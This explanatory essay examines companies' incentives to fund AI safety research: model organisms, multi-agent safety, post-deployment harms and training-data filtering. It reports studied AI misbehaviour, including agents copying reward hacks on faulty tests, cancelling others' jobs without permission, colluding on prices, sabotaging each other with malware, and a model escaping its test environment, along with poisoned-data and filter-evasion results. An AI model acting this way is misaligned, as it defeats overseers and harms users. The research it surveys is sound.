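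Supporters of safety companies usually cite cybersecurity as an example. As break-ins became more expensive, businesses began to spend heavily on protection, and companies such as CrowdStrike grew large by providing it. A safety company may keep its methods secret, but supporters reply that often nobody would develop them otherwise.

Critics answer that customers have little reason to pay for protecting other people. A safety company that needs revenue may therefore drift towards ordinary product improvements. Critics often mention OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit with a safety mission, created a for-profit arm in 2019 and had dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement by 2024. But companies do not always yield to commercial pressure. Anthropic, another developer with a safety mission, risked a $200 million Pentagon contract by insisting on limits to the military use of its models.

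Both companies mainly build AI systems, so their histories are only indirect evidence about firms that sell safety products. The critics' argument about customers applies more directly, and cybersecurity largely supports it, since a business that buys protection from hackers is mostly protecting itself. For-profit companies are therefore a promising way to develop tools that stop an AI agent from deleting or leaking a customer's data. These companies are less likely to find buyers for a test of whether a model would help a stranger make a weapon, unless a law requires developers to buy one or developers fear being held responsible for a resulting attack.

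## Safety research that AI companies have little reason to do

Customers noticed the effects of human feedback training, so companies paid for it. Many other kinds of safety research would make little or no difference that customers could notice. A government or charity that wants to fund neglected research has to guess which kinds companies will do anyway. In 2024, three researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, tried to predict this from what companies had published.

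### What companies published up to 2024

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, collected papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024. They looked through the companies' websites and searched a preprint archive for papers with safety terms in the title and a first author at one of the three companies. They kept research that could help prevent large-scale accidents or misuse, and left out research on systems already in use. They sorted the resulting 80 papers into 11 kinds of research by reading the titles and abstracts, and used a language model to check the sorting.

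Nearly two-thirds of the papers were about either improving human feedback (31 papers, or 39 per cent) or explaining what happens inside a model, which is called interpretability (19 papers, or 24 per cent). Another 10 were about keeping models reliable when they receive unusual or hostile requests, and 9 about testing models for dangerous properties. The remaining 11 covered five other subjects. None were about multi-agent safety, which deals with harm that arises when AI systems interact.

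A count like this misses safety research that companies don't publish. A company may withhold research because it would also help competitors build better models or show attackers how to get round a defence, or because nobody wants to spend time writing a paper. The zero for multi-agent safety is also too low. The search missed DeepMind's Melting Pot, a set of simulated situations for testing whether AI agents cooperate, for reasons such as a title without the right keywords or a first author who worked elsewhere. The researchers' first version also left out some relevant papers because of a fault in their code, which they corrected.

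To allow for unpublished work, Delaney and colleagues also asked what reasons a company would have to do each kind of research. They considered usefulness, reputation and regulation, but not exclusive use or the personal values of founders and staff. On this basis, they expected companies to keep neglecting research on multi-agent safety, model organisms and safety by design.

### Three predictions

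A model organism is an AI model that researchers have deliberately given a fault in order to study it, much as biologists study diseases in mice. Delaney and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained models to be deceptive and found that they generally stayed deceptive after standard safety training. Companies had published one paper on model organisms.

Companies seem to have incentives not to study model organisms, which are AI models deliberately given a dangerous fault such as deception. These models are simpler than the best commercial ones, so studying them teaches a company little about improving its products. News that a company has built a deceptive AI could alarm the public. The results could also encourage new regulation, and a company that has shown how its products might fail is easier to sue for negligence if they do. The risk of being sued is the most worrying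 of these incentives because it rewards a company for not looking for faults. But if researchers tried hard to produce a dangerous fault and couldn't, the result could help a company by providing evidence against strict rules.

Multi-agent safety covers several problems. Two self-driving cars may fail to cooperate and collide. Pricing programs may work together to keep prices high, as some petrol stations' programs appear to have done. Systems may also cause harm that nobody intended, as in the "flash crash" of 2010, when interactions between trading programs helped to wipe roughly a trillion dollars off the stock market briefly. Delaney and colleagues thought that companies would neglect these problems because it is hard to say who is to blame when several systems cause an accident together. The same difficulty makes it hard to write a law. Competitors might also have to test their systems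 together, which could raise concerns under competition law.

Safety by design means building AI systems that are safe for reasons someone can state and check in advance. Developers now mostly test a finished model and release it if they don't find anything too dangerous. The alternatives include mathematical proofs that a system will stay below a certain level of risk, more exact theories of what goals and agency are, and AI modelled closely on the human brain. All of these may take many years, and the first systems built this way might be less capable than ordinary ones. A company that needs a better product next year has little use for them. The British government has committed £59 million to one such programme, so companies are not the only source of funding.

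Delaney and colleagues expected companies to do somewhat more on the other small subjects, including honesty and methods for containing models that their own developers do not trust.

### Model organisms and safety by design since 2024

The prediction about model organisms was wrong, because Anthropic has built them repeatedly. In one exercise, called an auditing game, researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (2026), which introduces a larger collection of models with hidden behaviours. Anthropic has since released an open copy of the auditing game model for other researchers. In November 2025, it also tested lie detection methods on a varied set of deliberately dishonest models.

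OpenAI has done similar work. Outside researchers had found that training its GPT-4o model to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) produced the same effect under a range of other conditions. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, published in October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic told Claude to write training data that would pass a safety screen and still corrupt a small research model. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly by writing fiction and role-play.

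Delaney and colleagues had underestimated how useful these models would be. A company that wants to check its products for hidden faults needs to know whether its checks work, and it can only be sure by trying them on a model whose fault it already knows. *AuditBench* adds that a model that reveals its fault as soon as someone asks is too easy a test, so researchers also train some models to hide their behaviour. The experiments can also be fairly cheap, since a small model is often enough. Delaney and colleagues were not confident in their forecast, however. They noted that Anthropic's researchers had pioneered the approach and might continue with it against the company's commercial interests.

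The prediction about safety by design has held up better, although one recent project seems at first to contradict it. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in a project with its partner Theorem. Proofs of this kind used to take years, and the one for the seL4 operating system kernel took 20 person-years.

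These proofs are about ordinary software. They can show, for example, that certain programs will never crash with a memory error on inputs up to a given size. To prove that a chatbot will never help anyone make a weapon, someone would first have to define "help" precisely enough for a computer to check, then connect that definition to billions of numbers inside the model. This may eventually become more realistic as proofs get easier to produce. But Anthropic also has a good commercial reason to work on secure software, because its customers use Claude to write code. That reason doesn't apply to finding a different way to build Claude.

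### Agents working for one owner

Research on multi-agent safety has grown since companies began selling AI agents that work in teams. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) studied whether a team behaves as safely as a single agent running on the same model. The researchers came from Harvard, the Constellation Institute and Anthropic, and Anthropic's fellowship programme supported the study.

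In their main experiment, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers asked for a program that would catch at least 95 per cent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 of them at $4,000 each. Even if it sent the other 73 patients home at $500 each, the average would be $1,445. The agents therefore had to choose between exceeding the cost limit and leaving more patients with sepsis untreated.

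Sometimes one agent did the whole job, and sometimes a project manager split it into eight parts and gave each to a different agent. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for two other Claude models, and 5 points or less for the two least capable models.

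Better models do not always make worse teams. In a second experiment, the agents built a program to recommend news articles and had to choose between attracting readers and avoiding misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer therefore cannot tell how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of a team on a different task.

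To find out what had gone wrong, the researchers had another Claude model check the agents' records for whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed that it was missing sick patients, and tried to fix it. Teams were less likely to do these things because each agent tended to stay within its own part of the job. Across all five models, single agents scored 24.1 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. When the researchers compared runs that were alike in these three behaviours, the difference fell to 3.9 points. By this measure, the behaviours explain 84 per cent of the gap. They explained much less on the news task.

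Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The best remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety, with the power to change any part of the program, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start. This brought the sepsis teams back to about the level of a single agent. Companies have good reason to develop and use this remedy, since a hospital that bought a team of agents would not want a program that missed dying patients.

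Agents in a team may also copy each other's cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments run at Harvard Business School with 20,111 agents. The agents worked on programming problems that each had one faulty automatic test, which correct code failed. An agent could report the fault or accept the failure, but the only way to pass was to cheat, which the instructions forbade.

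One OpenAI model cheated 7 per cent of the time when it worked alone. In teams with a shared record of past work, it cheated 94 per cent of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, and 4 per cent of the time when the record held only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats in one experiment, 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated.

Warnings from honest agents worked better. When one agent in a team cheated, 61 of 80 teammates cheated too. That number fell to 12 after one warning and to 2 after two warnings. But if the record already showed the cheat as accepted, most agents cheated despite a warning.

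Vaid also planted a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so how far cheating spreads seems to depend heavily on the task.

Some models are also more prone to copying cheats than others. All the OpenAI models in the experiments cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, while Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test every time. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so neither company can claim to have solved the problem. But Opus 5.5's result suggests that a developer can make some progress alone by training its own model not to follow bad examples.

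### Agents working for different owners

Someone who owns a whole team of agents can appoint a safety lead or change the rules. This is harder when the agents belong to different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent acting for a whole group with separate agents that each acted for one person, using 77 scenarios in four settings and models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. One of the three researchers works at Anthropic, and the other two did the work through its fellowship programme.

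In one setting, researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. A single agent running on Claude Opus 5 achieved 64 per cent of the best possible result. Separate agents achieved 30 per cent when they could message each other and 7 per cent when they could not. In larger groups, many agents did nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66 per cent in groups of four to 10 per cent in groups of sixteen.

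The OpenAI and Alibaba agents cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, while Claude Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually had better total results. A developer that measured only total output would therefore see no reason to stop it, even though the users whose jobs were cancelled would object.

In another setting, each patient's agent tried to get an urgent appointment at a fully booked clinic and had to find a new time for anyone it displaced. When information about the patients arrived in pieces, separate agents running on one OpenAI model succeeded 57 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for a single agent. Across all the clinic scenarios, better instructions raised the success rate of separate Claude Opus 5 agents from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, above the 84.3 per cent that a single agent achieved without them.

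In a third group of scenarios, which involved shared food orders and travel bookings, the agents often ordered or booked before reading a message about what somebody wanted. Paliskara and colleagues repeated failed runs with a check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. Claude Opus 5 honoured the request in 73 per cent of these runs, compared with 46 per cent when runs were repeated without the check.

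A clinic or a food delivery service could have good reason to pay for such fixes, since it runs the platform and wants its customers to come back. But agents often interact where nobody runs the platform. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three to eight Claude agents sold the same product, each trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents could talk privately, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they could not talk, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list.

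Price fixing is a particularly difficult case because it benefits the sellers who own the agents. The buyers who paid the higher prices would not be customers of the company that made the agents. Making an agent more useful to its owner would then make the problem worse. Competition law may deter some sellers, but it would be hard to prove in court that agents had an agreement if they never exchanged a message.

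In another Anthropic experiment, a newer model settled conflicts between agents more often than two older ones did. Three agents were told to rewrite the same program in three different languages, but were not told about each other. They soon began to sabotage one another, locking accounts and even writing malware that copied itself. With the two older models, most runs ended in force or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent ended in a truce, although sometimes only after one agent had locked the others out. All the agents were Claude models, however, and agents from competing companies may find it harder to reach an agreement.

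Unclear blame weakens the incentive. Suppose agents from four developers trade in the same market, and their combined behaviour will cause a crash that costs the public $200 million unless new research, costing $30 million, prevents it. A court has a 30 per cent chance of tracing the crash to one of the four developers, each equally likely. Each developer then expects to save 0.3 × $200 million / 4, or $15 million, by preventing the crash, so none will pay for the research alone. Together they would expect to save $60 million. If a single developer's agent were going to cause the same damage and the court was certain to find out, that developer would save the full $200 million.

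The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) also treats agents under a single organisation's control separately in its report on multi-agent systems. This distinction explains why the forecast about multi-agent safety was only partly right. Companies now study teams of agents because they sell them. Anthropic has also helped pay for research on agents with different owners, but the commercial reasons for such research are still weak.

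Routine testing has also fallen behind. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, points out that groups of agents coordinated in several recent cyberattacks and attempted attacks on outside organisations. Yet apart from some basic multi-agent tests for Claude Opus 5, Anderson found only one in the safety reports that developers publish with new models, a simulated competition between businesses. Anderson works for the Cooperative AI Foundation, a nonprofit that supports this kind of research and so has an interest in showing that more is needed, but anyone can check the reports.

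Universities will struggle to do this research without help. Running 74 of the *Worse Together* scenarios once each, with separate Claude Opus 5 agents, used about 3.4 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. Paliskara and colleagues think most researchers cannot yet afford such experiments. Funders could help by paying for computing as well as salaries.

### Harms from systems already in use

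Delaney and colleagues left out research on AI systems after their release. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, looked for it in 9,439 papers on generative AI that five companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. They searched titles and abstracts for words connected with high-risk uses and harms, such as hospitals, finance, misinformation and copyright. Only 4 per cent of the companies' papers and 6 per cent of the universities' papers matched. Six company papers dealt with behaviour such as persuasion and flattery, and none dealt with addiction or emotional attachment to chatbots.

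Companies may avoid these subjects because the findings could be used against them in court. Character.AI, for example, has faced lawsuits alleging that its chatbots are addictive and encourage teenagers to harm themselves. A company in that position has little to gain from publishing a study of how attached teenagers become to its product. Outside researchers would need the company's conversation records to do the study themselves.

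But the universities' share was only slightly higher, even though universities don't face lawsuits over chatbots. Lack of data probably explains part of this. Strauss and colleagues propose giving approved researchers protected access to companies' records and, in return, shielding companies from some legal claims. Academics may also prefer other subjects. Conference reviewers in computer science tend to reward new methods, and they may not see a careful study of how people use an existing product as one.

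The percentages are rough because a keyword search misses papers that use other words and picks up papers unrelated to safety. Only 18 per cent of the finance papers and 26 per cent of the medical papers were about safety or reliability. Companies also monitor their products and correct faults without publishing anything, so users may be better protected than the figures suggest.

More recent figures suggest that the shortage has continued. *Brainrot* (2026) examined about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025. More than 2,000 were about safety, but only 10 were about harm to people's mental health or abilities, such as addiction or losing a skill through relying on AI.

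### Rating the incentives

The table rates eight kinds of research on the four incentives a company might have to fund them. The ratings are judgements based on the evidence above, not measurements. "Against" means the incentive discourages the research.

| Kind of research | Exclusive use | More useful product | Reputation and liability | Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback training | Some | Strong | Some | Weak |
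| Tests for dangerous abilities | Weak | Weak | Some | Strong |
| Interpretability | Weak | Some | Some | Weak |
| Model organisms | Weak | Some | Against | Weak |
| Safety of one owner's team of agents | Some | Strong | Some | Weak |
| Safety between different owners' agents | Weak | Some | Weak | Weak |
| Safety by design | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Harms from systems in use | Weak | Some | Against | Weak |

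Some of these ratings hide large differences in companies' incentives. Customers want agents that can book a restaurant with other people's agents, so a company has a reason to study failures to cooperate, but it has almost no reason to study collusion that profits its customers. Similarly, users may leave a chatbot that gives them wrong information but stay with one that makes them dependent.

A strong incentive can also produce poor research. Delaney and colleagues warn that companies may design safety tests that their own models can easily pass. They therefore think governments and charities should fund independent tests, no matter how much companies spend on their own.

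### Research out of conviction

Founders and staff may also pay for safety research because they think it is important, a fifth possible reason that the table leaves out. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind were all founded partly to reduce the dangers of AI. Delaney and colleagues knew this but left it out of their forecast because they could not tell how such values would affect which subjects companies research, and because they thought companies might become more interested in profit as the stakes grew.

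The forecast was probably wrong in part because companies do some safety research out of conviction. Interpretability brings no quick commercial benefit, yet it was the second most common subject in 2024, and Anthropic had written most of the papers. Delaney and colleagues suggested that this might have more to do with Anthropic's values and history than with the incentives that all companies share. Anthropic has since given away the software it uses to automate alignment research. Anthropic (2026) reports tests of harmful behaviour in its own models and those of five other developers.

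A sceptic could find selfish motives for all of this. Testing competitors' models may make a company's own look better, and free software attracts attention. Safety research also helps with hiring, since some talented people will only work for a company that takes the risks seriously. As long as a company needs these people, their convictions can influence it even if its managers don't share them. That influence may shrink as AI systems do more of the research.

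Several changes since 2024 suggest that commercial pressure can weaken a company's stated values. OpenAI disbanded its team working on how to control AI systems much more capable than people, though one of the team's leaders continued similar work at Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which the nonprofit grades AI companies on safety, describes how Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models and gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. Military work is separate from safety research, and some people support it on principle, but the reversals show that a company can give up a public commitment within two years when large contracts are available.

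There is also some weak evidence about research itself. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used a language model to classify the titles of 86 items from Anthropic's blog, 59 from OpenAI's and 233 DeepMind papers. The share about safety fell at Anthropic and rose at the other two. A commenter on the study pointed out that it missed Anthropic's separate alignment blog, where many of its safety posts appear. Another noted that companies publish little of their work on making language models more capable. The fall may therefore reflect where Anthropic publishes, or how much it now has to announce about its products.

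None of these cases isolates the influence of investors, who may care about safety themselves or may not notice a small research budget. They are more likely to object to large costs. Training a small model to misbehave, or paying a few outside fellows to study teams of agents, costs very little compared with building a leading model. Delaying a release for months, or removing a feature that customers like, could cost far more. Companies' concern for safety is therefore more likely to lead them to do safety research than to use a safety technique that hurts their sales.

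A committed company cannot make other developers use its research, and the Future of Life Institute gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. The research is also at risk when it depends on one company's convictions. Anthropic supported much of the recent work on model organisms and multi-agent safety, and if new managers or a bad year led it to stop, no competitor would have a commercial reason to take over.

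## Filtering dangerous material out of training data

Training-data filtering is more like an off-patent drug than any other AI safety technique in use. The idea is simple and published, nobody owns it, and every developer could use the result of a decisive test. That test would be very expensive because it requires training a leading AI model twice, once with filtering and once without.

The developer removes the documents that teach a dangerous skill and trains the model from scratch on the rest. It has to start from scratch because methods that try to erase knowledge after training tend only to hide it, and a little more training often brings it back. To find out whether the filter worked, the developer also has to compare the model with a second one trained on the unfiltered text, both on the dangerous subject and on everything else.

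Filtering matters most for open-weight models. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and some developers publish them so that anyone can download and run the model. A company that keeps its weights private can screen what users ask and ban people who misuse the model. Someone who has downloaded the weights can turn off the screening and retrain the model to stop refusing requests, and the developer cannot recall the copies. But if the model never learned the dangerous material, removing safeguards won't reveal it, and the user has to teach it to the model.

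### The Deep Ignorance experiment

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough public test of this filtering. The researchers came from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Oxford University. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, donated the computing power they used to develop the filters. A British academic computing cluster supported their attacks on the finished models, and a fellowship paid part of O'Brien's costs. The paper lists no funding from a leading AI developer.

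The researchers started with 24,453 scientific papers that experts had chosen for a public test called WMDP. The papers cover biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself, so the researchers could publish their results safely. A language model read papers from this set and listed terms that rarely appear elsewhere. *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI's blog post about the study, reports about 6,000 terms in the list and more than 400 million documents in the training collection.

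The strict filter removed every document that contained at least two of the terms, about 8 per cent of the total. A milder version used the same rule for most of the training, but for the last 50 billion tokens it passed the suspect documents to a small AI classifier and kept those classified as harmless. In the most elaborate setup, filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computing needed to train a model.

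The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (weights) on 550 billion tokens each. The table shows how often the models answered correctly. On both weapons-related tests, guessing would score about 25 per cent.

| Test | No filter | Strict filter | Milder filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons-related biology, choosing from four answers | 43.0 per cent | 35.4 per cent | 34.0 per cent |
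| Weapons-related biology, judging each answer separately | 36.3 per cent | 24.4 per cent | 26.8 per cent |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9 per cent | 43.2 per cent | 44.8 per cent |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1 per cent | 55.5 per cent | 57.9 per cent |

The filtered models did better than chance on the first test, but multiple-choice questions can contain clues to their answers. Always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent on that test's original version. The researchers removed the questions that were easiest to guess, though some clues may have remained. The second test is harder to answer from such clues, and the filtered models did about as well on it as guessing would. Filtering hardly changed the models' general ability.

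The researchers next tried to teach the models the missing knowledge by training them on the WMDP papers. Earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps of such retraining, or fewer. The filtered models resisted it for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. They also still lacked the knowledge after retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text, which quickly undid circuit breaking, a rival method that disrupts how a finished model handles harmful topics.

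This is a large improvement, but the attack took only 17 hours on two chips, which would cost little more than $100 to rent, so an attacker could easily afford to continue for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think good training material would be harder to find, since making the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000.

The filtered models could still answer questions about a relevant paper when the researchers gave them its abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it the paper. This weakness matters more now that AI agents routinely search the web.

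Filtering also seems to work better on facts than on behaviour. When other researchers earlier removed toxic text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs particular documents to learn a precise scientific fact but can pick up rudeness, or a willingness to help with anything, from almost anywhere in its training data.

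### Anthropic's experiment and later work

Anthropic published a similar experiment in the same month, August 2025. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data and trained pairs of models from scratch. The filter cut the score on a test of weapons knowledge from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Guessing would score 25, so the filter removed a third of the model's lead over chance. The models showed no significant loss in general knowledge, code, prose or ordinary science.

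The effect looks small partly because the unfiltered model had so little of this knowledge that filtering could lower its score by at most 8.7 points. Chen and colleagues did not test whether retraining would restore the knowledge.

They also learned that cheap tests can lead researchers to choose the wrong filter. They first tested several classifiers on documents that an AI model had written for the purpose. A large Claude model with written instructions did best, but running it on all the training text was too expensive, so they used it only to double-check what a smaller classifier had flagged. Models trained on the resulting text knew slightly more about weapons than models trained on unfiltered text. The smaller classifier worked better alone. They could discover this only by training the models, which is the expensive part of the work.

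O'Brien, in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, welcomed Anthropic's result as similar to that of *Deep Ignorance*, and thinks there may be other simple changes to training data that nobody has properly tried. A newer idea is to remove individual tokens instead of whole documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tested this with medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. With the filter, models with 1.8 billion parameters needed about 7,000 times as much computing to learn medicine. The effect grew with the size of the model, which suggests that filtering may work on the largest ones.

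### Why Moonshot filtered its model

The best commercial example is the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which removed hacking-related material from part of the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model released in October 2026. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how the company tested the effect. The model received the source code of software such as the Linux kernel and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, and had to use the flaw to run its own commands. A version trained on unfiltered data succeeded on 90.5 per cent of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version on 81 per cent. The previous model, K3, had scored 33.3 per cent, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

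Moonshot said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*). The company probably gave up little by limiting this capability. Few customers pay for a model that can break into the Linux kernel, although some security teams would use one to check their own software. Moonshot also kept the general coding tasks in the training. The model scored 65.7 per cent on a demanding coding test, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*.

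Moonshot also had unusually good reasons to avoid blame. In July the White House accused it of using banned American chips. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the US science adviser also accused Moonshot of training K3 on the output of an Anthropic model. In August K3 attracted more scrutiny for escaping a test environment to look up the answers online. British and American government institutes had also examined K3 together, in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), so Moonshot could expect them to test its next model.

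About a week before the release, China proposed export controls on AI that generates malware. That was too late to have prompted the filtering, although Moonshot may have seen such rules coming. Nobody outside the company knows how much any of these pressures mattered, and Moonshot may have meant what it said. But reputation and regulation gave it reasons to filter, whereas the maker of a generic drug has no such reasons to test the drug for a new use.

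### What the remaining 81 per cent means

Without the filter, the score would have risen by 57.2 points from K3 to K3.1 Pro. The filter reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth, so by that measure it did not work very well.

However, Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, so the new filter could not remove anything K3 had already learned. Hacking is also harder to separate from useful knowledge than weapons biology is. Maier reports that Moonshot traced the hacking skill to security material scattered through its general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning. Even without that material and those tasks, a model that understands a program well enough to repair it will often understand how to break it. The result is therefore a much stronger reason to doubt filtering for hacking skills than filtering for biology.

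AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that, on three new simulated computer networks, the released model did about as well as an Anthropic model from June 2026. No open-weight model had done so before. Neither model completed the hardest network. The result fits Moonshot's stated aim of staying behind the best closed models, but anyone can now download a model that is very capable at hacking.

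Filtering by one company has a limited effect if others don't do the same. Moonshot reported that an open model from its competitor DeepSeek scored 85.7 per cent on the same test, higher than the filtered Kimi. An attacker who wants the skill that Moonshot removed may be able to get some of it from DeepSeek's model.

### What a full-scale test would cost

Nobody has published a comparison of filtered and unfiltered models trained from scratch at the size of the leading commercial ones. A rough estimate of its cost starts from the number of calculations that training requires, which is about

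6 × parameters × tokens

For a model that uses only some of its parameters at a time, only the active ones count toward the total number of training calculations. Moonshot's K2, for example, had 32 billion active parameters and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which gives about 3 × 10^24 calculations. The table assumes that a rented chip costs $2.50 an hour and performs 1.4 × 10^18 useful calculations in that time. The largest developers don't publish their totals, so the last row assumes 5 × 10^26 calculations, about what outside analysts estimated for the largest models of 2025.

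| Size of model | Calculations per model | Cost of one model | Cost of a filtered and unfiltered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep Ignorance* | 3 × 10^22 | $56,000 | $110,000 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 × 10^24 | $5 million | $11 million |
| A leading model | 5 × 10^26 | $900 million | $1.8 billion |

These figures could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. Developers that own their chips pay less, but the estimate excludes the cost of staff, failed attempts and the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The newest models may also need more computing than assumed in the table.

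A developer that was going to train one model anyway would pay extra only for the second model, about $900 million. That would fund more than 30 trials the size of RECOVERY. Very few companies could afford the second model, and each would rather spend the money on a better model.

Anyone else would need more than money to run the test. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of safety methods, notes that filtering requires large datasets, access to the training process and a lot of computing. A government could rent the chips, but it would still need data, methods and engineers from a leading developer, which would have little reason to publish a disappointing result about its own product.

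It would be cheaper to train pairs of smaller models at several sizes and see whether the effect grows or shrinks. Pairs at a thousandth, a three-hundredth and a hundredth of the leading scale would cost about $26 million in total, close to what RECOVERY received in grants. EleutherAI and Geodesic Research have wanted to do such a study but lacked the computing power.

Such a study would be well worth the money, but small models cannot carry out the long, complicated projects that people worry about, so researchers can test only which facts the models have learned. A much more capable model might also work out the missing facts from the science left in its training data, or find them online.

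### The cost of using the filter

Using a filter is far cheaper than testing one at full scale. It would add less than 1 per cent to the cost of training, or less than $9 million for a model that costs $900 million to train. The percentage should be lower for large models, because they don't need a larger classifier.

The larger cost of filtering comes from removing useful knowledge along with the dangerous kind. Chen and colleagues found that an overly aggressive filter mainly damaged a model's knowledge of ordinary chemistry and biology, which drug companies and universities need. If a developer with $5 billion in yearly sales lost 1 per cent of its sales to a competitor with an unfiltered model, that would be $50 million a year, more than five times what the filtering cost.

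A closed-weight developer can also screen questions and answers, which is easier than filtering training data. It can correct a mistake in the screen within days, whereas correcting a filter that missed something means training the model again. Filtering could still be a second line of defence. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could filter its model's training data and then give trusted customers access to a separate database of the sensitive material, which would win back some of the lost sales.

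Developers may begin by filtering out the material most likely to embarrass them. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says the developer removed sexual content and sensitive personal data and left more specific filters for "individual harms" to the future, though this is only one case. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mentioned filtering for harmful content in 2025, but none gave precise details of what they had removed or how well it had worked. Filtering may therefore be more common than the published evidence suggests, but outsiders can learn little from it.

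### How close the parallel is

A developer that ran the full-scale test and published the result would be in much the same position as a company that proved metformin treats cancer. But, as with human feedback training, the developer could instead keep the result to itself, and its competitors would have to go without it or pay to repeat the test.

The parallel is weakest on who can do the testing. A university can buy metformin from any manufacturer and test it without help from a company that might dislike the result. Testing filtering on a leading AI model requires an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data, which nobody can buy and only a few companies can make. If those companies decline, a funder cannot get one made, however much it offers.

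Getting developers to adopt filtering is also harder than getting hospitals to adopt dexamethasone, which they began using within days because it saved their own patients. A filter mostly protects people other than the developer's customers, and the customers notice only the knowledge the model has lost. Unless a law requires filtering, a developer's main reason to adopt it is the fear of being blamed for an attack, and that fear was unusually strong at Moonshot.

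Leading AI models also change every few months, so a $1.8 billion comparison might soon need repeating. RECOVERY's finding about dexamethasone will still apply decades from now because the drug stays the same.

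## What AI safety laws make companies pay for

No American or European law requires developers to filter weapons-related material out of their training data. Such a law could make up for the lack of paying customers, because companies would have to use the technique even if they couldn't profit from it. But most AI safety laws let companies choose their own techniques, and they do little to fund research into which techniques work.

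### Four kinds of rule

Some laws require companies to use a particular technique. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies whose systems generate text, pictures, sound or video to put a machine-readable mark in the output, so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. Few customers would pay for such a mark, and some would pay to avoid it. Yet *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) reports that more than 180 organisations have signed a code of practice on marking. One of them, OpenAI, has extended its marks to audio. A rule like this gives companies a strong reason to adopt a technique, but lawmakers could write it only because researchers had already worked out how to mark AI output.

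Other rules require a result and let companies decide how to reach it. Suppose a law banned open-weight models that could learn weapons biology from a few days of retraining. Filtering training data is one of the few known methods that might meet this standard, so developers would have a reason to test and improve it. Each would still prefer to let a competitor pay for the research and then copy the method. Such rules also need a reliable way to measure the result, which doesn't yet exist for many AI dangers.

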